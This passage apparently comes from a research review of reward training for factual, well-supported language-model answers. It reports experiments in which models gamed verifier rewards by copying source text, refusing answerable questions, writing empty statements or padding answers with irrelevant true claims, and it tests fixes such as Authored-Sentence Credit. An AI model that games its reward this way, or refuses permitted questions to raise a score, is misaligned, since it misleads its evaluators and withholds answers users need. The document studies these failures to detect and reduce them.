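| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

With GRPO alone, the reward came close to its maximum, while the answers shrank to about a fifth of their original length and lost much of their correct content. After training, 81.0% of the answers had no self-written sentences. Copying can't explain the whole increase, because at the original support rates even fully copied answers would average only 95.8. A held-out checker also accepted 96.1% of the few remaining self-written sentences, up from 82.5% before training.

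Llama-3.1-8B raised the same reward in a different way. Its answers became statements such as "A film was made", which scored 99.8 on the reward but 0.5 on exact match. Its share of copied words fell to 4.6%, so checking only for copying would have missed the problem.

These two runs are extreme cases because they had no KL penalty, unlike Huang and colleagues' citation training and Binary RAR. With a KL penalty, copying in the Qwen run stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative.

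The copy penalty cut copying sharply, but the model then declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. A refusal contains few copied words, and the verifier often classifies it as supported. Across all the models and question sets in the main experiment, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions the passages at least partly answered.

DPO also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs of answers with nearly equal amounts of copying, the trained model still copied 44.9% of its words. The verifier is more likely to accept a self-written sentence if its wording stays close to a passage, so selecting better-supported answers can lead to copying even when both answers in each pair copy the same amount.

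### Authored-Sentence Credit, step by step

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every word in an answer the same advantage. Suppose the model writes one answer with three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another with two supported sentences in its own words and one unsupported sentence. The rewards are 1 and 0.67, so GRPO reinforces every sentence in the first answer with an advantage of +1, including the copied one, and suppresses every sentence in the second with an advantage of −1, including the two supported ones.

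Pham and colleagues changed both the reward and the comparison in a method they call Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). It works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, using the supplied passages.
2. Each sentence goes through three tests. It earns nothing if it is copied, if the verifier would accept it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it.
3. A sentence that passes earns more credit the more confident the verifier is. If p is the verifier's probability that the passages support it, the credit is

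$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right).$$

4. The program turns the credits into advantages with GRPO's usual formula, but it compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers instead of comparing whole answers.
5. Every word takes the advantage of its own sentence, and GRPO otherwise proceeds as usual, with the KL penalty.

A sentence with p = 0.5 gets no credit, one with p = 0.75 gets 0.58, and one with p = 0.9 gets 0.85. If the four good sentences in the two-answer example all earn the same credit, each has an advantage of +0.71, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one each have −1.41. With the ordinary reward, deleting the unsupported sentence raises the advantage of every other sentence in its answer, but it would no longer do so here.

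ASC doesn't test whether a sentence helps answer the question. When asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, an ASC-trained model gave the tax rules and then explained how winners can choose between a lump sum and annual payments. The passage supports the sentence about payment options, so ASC can give it full credit. Amatya and colleagues examined this weakness in factuality rewards by scoring answers both with and without their irrelevant claims.

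### Results under a held-out judge

The main experiment used two Qwen and two Llama models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Pham and colleagues tested them on ASQA and RAGTruth, which also supplied training questions, and on ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which were kept out of training. This gave 20 combinations of model and test set.

Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judged whether the passages supported each self-written sentence. The researchers compared ASC with the two penalized versions of GRPO and with a reward for individual supported sentences, similar to the one Huang and colleagues used. The next table gives averages over the 20 combinations, calculated from the published scores. A separate held-out checker counted the supported self-written sentences, and Gemma compared whole answers and chose the winners.

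| Training | Reward | Self-written sentences with errors | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.5 | 13.6% | 1.6 | 34.0% | 4.8% | – |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7 | 9.0% | 1.4 | 35.1% | 18.6% | 43.6% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 90.2 | 9.1% | 1.5 | 15.1% | 30.6% | 34.8% |
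| Sentence reward | 92.2 | 8.3% | 1.6 | 39.0% | 5.5% | 49.5% |
| ASC | 90.6 | 8.8% | 2.3 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 51.0% |

Pham and colleagues report that every reward lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences, with a median cut of 38% for ASC and 31% to 36% for the other methods. The sentence reward did slightly better than ASC in the plain averages, which give more weight to the error-prone Llama models. It also had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models.

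ASC's clearest advantage was that models wrote more supported sentences of their own. The number rose in all 20 combinations, by a median of 46%. With the KL penalty alone, models usually lowered their error rate, but the Llama models copied more and the Qwen models refused far more questions, especially on ELI5 and ExpertQA.

Pham and colleagues report shortcuts in 55 of 60 results for the three other methods. They count as a shortcut any increase of more than 3 percentage points in copying, empty sentences or refusals, or any fall of more than 15% in length. With a limit of 10 points instead of 3, the count drops to 29. The sentence reward is the main borderline case, because it raised copying by a median of only 3.8 points and barely changed the number of supported self-written sentences. The evidence of reward hacking is much stronger for the other two methods on the Qwen models, where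 refusals reached 44% with the KL penalty and 80% with the copy penalty.

The reward also poorly predicted which answers readers might prefer. GRPO with the KL penalty had the highest reward, but Gemma rated its answers below the untrained model's. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a second judge, ranked the methods in the same order as Gemma and rated ASC's answers about equal to the untrained model's.

When Pham and colleagues removed the copy test from ASC for Qwen3.5-9B, the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. Removing the test for empty sentences raised the error rate on ExpertQA from 3.7% to 7.5%. When the whole answer shared one advantage, the model wrote more supported sentences but also made more errors on four of the five test sets.

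Human annotators confirmed part of the improvement. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one self-written sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one after ASC training. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a relative reduction of 25%. With Gemma as the judge, the reduction for the same model and test set was 38%. The annotators also compared 75 pairs of answers, preferring the ASC model's in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, and rated the other 41 as ties. They did not check sentences before and after training with the other rewards, so the evidence that ASC improves self-written sentences the most comes from automatic judges.

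ASC also made models worse at declining to answer. After training, they answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused because the passages lacked the answer, and Gemma usually chose the refusals over the new answers. Each competing method had only one training run per model. The copy test can also miss close paraphrases, but Pham and colleagues looked for these and found fewer than before training in 17 of the 20 combinations.

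### An experiment with an exact true score

Gemma and the human annotators can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can calculate the right score. A set of rules determines whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all.

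The trained model explains a decision in a few sentences. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take, and minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. The true score is the F1 of the features that the explanation cites, so it falls if the explanation leaves out a necessary feature or adds an irrelevant one.

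Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with several flawed rewards while tracking the true score. One of these rewards checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. In one explanation, the model cited eight features, of which only three mattered. The explanation had a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a true score of 0.55, but it received a reward of 1.00 because adding irrelevant features can't make a sufficient set insufficient.

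After 150 training steps, the proxy score was 0.940 on 96 test cases from rule sets kept out of training, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true score fell to 0.639. When the researchers trained the same starting model with the true score as its reward, that score rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. The decline therefore came from the proxy rather than the training method.

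The padded explanations cited more features but used no more words than before, so a length check would have missed the change. Rewarding recall alone had a similar effect, with the proxy score reaching 0.974 while the true score dropped to 0.692. DR Tulu's citation reward has a related weakness, since it does not detect useless citations.

Other flaws did less harm. When a language model identified the cited features for the reward, it made some mistakes but usually ranked explanations in the right order, and the trained model's true score reached 0.865. The score was 0.821 when 5% of the features were randomly misread and 0.678 when 15% were. For a given amount of misranking, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. This supports Leung and colleagues' concern about lenient citation judges, although the ratio is uncertain.

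The exact score is possible only because the setting is artificial. Faithfulness here means naming the features that determined a decision under fixed rules, while in a research report it means staying within what the sources say. Those sources are ordinary prose, and nobody can list every set of passages that would justify a claim. The experiment also used a fixed program to detect which features an explanation mentioned, and no model had more than about 4 billion parameters.

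Even within this setting, the size of the damage varied. In the original experiment, training with the sufficiency proxy led to a true score 0.218 lower than training with the exact reward. In ten comparisons with different software, models or settings, the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. They also trained on rules adapted from 14 public access policies, where the proxy did no measurable damage. Decisions under these rules usually depended on one or two features, so the untrained model already scored 0.759, and 116 of the 150 training steps with the proxy produced no update.

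## Retraining five factuality methods on one benchmark, October 2026

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce five methods for making models more factual. They first tested each method in a setup close to its original one, then applied all five to the same model and scored the results the same way. The published gains had been hard to compare because no base model or test set appeared in all five papers.

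Three of the methods are FLAME, FactAlign and the reinforcement learning method of Xilun Chen and colleagues, which Amatya's team calls FactGRPO. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, train models on short questions with known answers.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives reasoning models a reward for correct answers and a smaller reward for declining to answer. The model loses a point for a wrong answer, but can earn back up to the whole point if Wikipedia supports the facts in its chain of thought.

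*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether a model knows the answer to each question by having it answer six times. It adds this estimate to the prompt and trains the model with PPO. A second model then corrects the answers using passages from Wikipedia.

### Results in each method's own setup

The table compares the published results with those of Amatya's team. Changes are in percentage points. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and Alpaca-Fact consists of the fact-seeking instructions in AlpacaEval.

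| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---:|---:|
| FLAME, biography FActScore compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, F1@100, released Llama-3-8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, F1@100, retrained Gemma-2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
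| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactGRPO, precision on Alpaca-Fact | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| FAITH, precision gained from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's factuality gain at about half its published size. They retrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 in full, and FLAME scored 54.2 on biographies, compared with 51.6 for standard training. Both scores are well above those Lin and colleagues published, so the difference between the two models is more informative than either score.

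FLAME's claim of no loss in helpfulness did not reproduce. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time, or 38.6% when adjusted for length. FLAME was already less helpful before DPO, when its supervised model won 19.3% of comparisons against the same opponent and the ordinary supervised model won 26.1%. However, Lin's team had not released its reward models, and the original judge was no longer available, so Amatya's team had to replace both.

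FactAlign's released model scored 2.68 points higher in F1@100 than its starting model on 190 LongFact prompts (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15), a smaller gain than the published one. Supported claims per answer rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0, so accuracy improved without the model writing more. The F1@100 gain was 3.13 points when the evidence came from Wikipedia instead of web search.

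The retrained Gemma-2B lost 2.64 points, but its training left out the general preference data, so the result doesn't test the full method. It agrees with the ablation in *FactAlign*, where the method also failed without this data. The omission is hard to understand, since the original data, UltraFeedback, is public.

### How KnowRL's score rose while its correct answers fell

KnowRL's released model reproduced the published rise on SimpleQA, but the score counts only the questions a model attempts. The original model declined 10.2% of the 500 questions and answered nine of the remaining 449 correctly. The trained model declined 93.0% and answered two of the remaining 35 correctly. The score therefore rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, although the trained model gave fewer correct answers.

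Ren and colleagues report refusals openly and present their increase after training as the model learning the limits of its knowledge. In one of their SimpleQA tests, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, so the model didn't get better at recalling facts, though users still benefit from fewer wrong answers.

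The reward encourages refusal. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. A model whose chance of being right is p therefore averages 3p − 1 points by answering, which is less than it would get by refusing whenever p is below two-thirds. The credit for supported reasoning can lower this threshold, but not below one half.

Whether the model learns to decline nearly every question depends on the training settings. In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of training questions. In a fifth run, which used both the supervised stage and the learning rate given in the paper, it declined about 0.2%. The released code sets a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's.

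### Short training for FactGRPO and FAITH

FactGRPO's precision rose by one to three points, but its answers became less detailed. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography and from 20.0 to 18.1 per Alpaca-Fact answer, whereas the original experiment found increases in both.

This run had 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number. It trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and kept the rest of the model fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues had trained the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the model had barely begun to learn the behavior the reward was meant to reinforce. Amatya's team had predicted a gain far below the published one before running the evaluation.

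The FAITH reproduction covered four of the five training stages, leaving out the model that corrects answers. PPO added 0.33 points of precision on questions the model was estimated to know, compared with a published gain of 1.20 points from the same stage. Precision rose clearly on two of the four question sets, barely changed on a third and fell on TriviaQA.

FAITH is supposed to encourage a model to decline questions it can't answer, but the retrained model almost never did so, even though the estimates marked 17% to 56% of the questions in each set as unknown. The reward that Dong and colleagues describe probably explains this. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, then adds or subtracts up to 2 points depending on the estimate for the question. Every answer to a given question gets the same adjustment, so declining earns no more than a wrong answer. The supervised examples also contain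 the reference answer for every question, including those marked as unknown.

### Five methods on the same model

Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The next table shows the results. Its figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other two SimpleQA columns.

| Training | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, declined | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, correct |
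|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 17.0% |

No method gave a statistically significant improvement on either set. FactGRPO and FAITH did much worse on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, both gave slightly more correct answers but many more wrong ones, because they attempted questions that the untrained model declined.

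The long-answer tests used 495 biographies and 253 Alpaca-Fact instructions. VeriScore scored the answers, and a language model labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. The filtered scores in the table below exclude the irrelevant claims.

| Training | Biographies, claims | Biographies, precision | Biographies, filtered precision | Biographies, filtered F1@20 | Alpaca-Fact, precision | Alpaca-Fact, filtered precision |
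|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two of the improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, which is an artifact of very short answers. After FAITH's supervised stage, the average biography was three words long, compared with 274 for the untrained model. An answer that gives only a person's occupation can have perfect precision, but its F1 score is close to zero because it contains so little.

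The other was FactGRPO's filtered F1 on biographies, which was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's. This gain depends on K, which the researchers had set to 20, the median number of claims in an earlier set of answers. Including the final FactGRPO run would have raised the median to 23, and with K at 23 the gain is no longer significant.

The reward stage changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 points from the supervised stage, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. None of these differences was significant. FactGRPO's wrong answers on SimpleQA also came from its supervised stage, after which the model already declined only 41.6% of the questions. Its supervised examples were long answers written after a chain of thought, which may have taught the model to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined.

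KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use online reinforcement learning, while FLAME and FactAlign train on stored answers. Neither group beat the untrained model, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer either kind of training.

### True claims that don't answer the question

VeriScore ignores relevance, so an answer can earn a high reward without addressing the question. In one example, a FactGRPO model had to write a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it might have no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named several famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward.

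If a biography makes five claims and two are supported, that part of the reward is 2/6, or 0.33. Adding ten true statements about the subject's profession raises it to 12/16, or 0.75, a gain far larger than the 0.1 that depends on the judge.

Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote long answers. These drops are large compared with most differences between the methods. FactGRPO had the highest precision on Alpaca-Fact before these claims were excluded, but tied for the lowest among these models afterwards.

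Amatya and colleagues describe the padding as reward hacking. Their results clearly show that the reward has this weakness, but give little evidence that training taught the model to exploit it. The final FactGRPO model wrote an average of 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages were 4.4 and 4.0. Chen's ablations, in which precision rose while the win rate fell, are better evidence of exploitation.

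### How much the checker affects the score

Changing the evidence source had an even larger effect than removing irrelevant claims. When the researchers rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the other models that wrote long answers also lost about 20 points. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

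FactGRPO's precision was slightly below the untrained model's when claims were checked against web search results, but significantly higher when they were checked against Wikipedia. This is a third significant improvement, outside the main benchmark. It shows that the main result depends partly on the evidence used, but it doesn't establish that FactGRPO works, since a Wikipedia article leaves out much that is true about a person.

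Other parts of the scoring were unstable too. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331 in an earlier scoring pass. On the short questions, replacing GPT-4o with an open judge, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, though FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the others.

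Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. They took 50 from each of the six models and balanced the sample between claims VeriScore had accepted and rejected. They worked separately and couldn't see the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300, such as a song title by itself, were not really claims.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both judged, and VeriScore matched their shared verdict on 84% of those claims. The 84% therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases. VeriScore matched the individual annotators less often, on 80% and 75% of claims.

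VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of claims that the evidence supported. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for all biography claims, the untrained model's precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This rough estimate suggests that VeriScore greatly undercounts supported claims.

The relevance filter was also too strict. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim, but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The drop of 4 to 15 points is therefore an upper limit on how much irrelevant claims had inflated precision.

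### Were the methods trained well enough?

The common benchmark is a fair test only if the training worked as intended, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. Amatya and colleagues scored each model's answers with the reward from its own method. After an adjustment for length, FLAME's answers earned less than the untrained model's, KnowRL's earned about the same, and FactAlign's earned slightly more. FactGRPO's earned much more, but only because the untrained model's answers lacked the required format. Most of the models had therefore not learned to raise their own reward by much, so their results can't show what would happen to factuality if they had.

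The small training budget is the most likely cause of FactGRPO's result. Training all the models for the common benchmark took about 140 GPU-hours in total, while Chen's team used 40 H100 processors to train a single model with reinforcement learning, not counting those that ran the checker. The use of adapters is a weaker objection for KnowRL and FAITH, whose original experiments also used them.

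But a short reinforcement learning run can't fully explain the FactGRPO results, which already differed from the original after the supervised stage. In the original experiment, that stage alone raised precision by 10.6 points on biographies and 9.9 on Alpaca-Fact. Amatya's team started from the same model and used the supervised examples that Chen and colleagues had released, but precision barely changed, ending the stage at 35.3% on biographies and 61.6% on Alpaca-Fact.

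One possible reason is that the model did not fully learn the behavior it was trained on. It is supposed to write a chain of thought before every answer. Every answer followed this format during reinforcement learning, but in the evaluation only 83% of biographies and 60% of Alpaca-Fact answers did, and almost no SimpleQA or TruthfulQA answers did. Differences in prompts or in how VeriScore was run could also matter, since the untrained model scored 9 points higher on biographies here than in the original paper.

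FLAME had a different problem on the common benchmark. The method is meant to train a model on its own answers, but for the supervised stage the researchers reused answers Llama-2-70B had written for the earlier experiment. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore learned from another model's knowledge, which Lin and colleagues had warned against.

Whether FAITH belongs in a test of long answers is also debatable. Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions and test FAITH only on that task. Amatya's team included long answers because Dong's paper presents FAITH as a general way to make language models more factual. The three-word biographies are fair evidence against that broader claim, but not against the results on short questions.

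Each method had only one training run. The significance tests account for the choice of questions, not for the variation between runs, so a second run could give a different result. The tests could detect differences of 2 to 4 points on some long-answer measures. They could have missed small improvements, but an improvement of 10 or 20 points would have been obvious.

Amatya's team had to make several substitutions because materials were missing. FLAME's code was unavailable, and the team recovered the FactGRPO prompts from other released data. The team wrote to all five groups about differences between the papers and the released materials, but only the FAITH group had replied when the paper came out. That group supplied the data for the correction model, too late for the experiments, and confirmed that it had lost the model's settings for Llama-3. None of the five groups appears to have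 published a response by early December 2026.

### What the reproduction refutes

The strongest negative result is for KnowRL, because it comes from the model Ren and colleagues released rather than a retrained one. That model's higher SimpleQA score did not come from more correct answers, so it isn't evidence of better recall. The result does not refute the claim that KnowRL makes a model give fewer wrong answers.

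The evidence against FLAME's claim about helpfulness is weaker but still substantial. The win rate fell far short of the published one, even though this experiment used the original model size and full training. The replacement reward models could have caused some of the loss, but anyone using FLAME should still measure helpfulness again instead of assuming it will be unaffected.

The common benchmark also shows that these methods do not reliably improve a modern chat model when other researchers apply them on a small budget. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through its developer's own training, so it may have had less room for improvement than the older pretrained models that Lin's team used.

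The reproduction fails to confirm FactGRPO's original gain but does not disprove it. Wen Luo and colleagues had also found almost no increase in precision when they retrained Llama-3.1-8B with the same reward, so two outside groups have now failed to get the published result. Both were retraining the method for a comparison, and neither repeated the full original experiment. Chen and colleagues have released their code and training data. If they also released the trained model, other researchers could check its answers without repeating the training.
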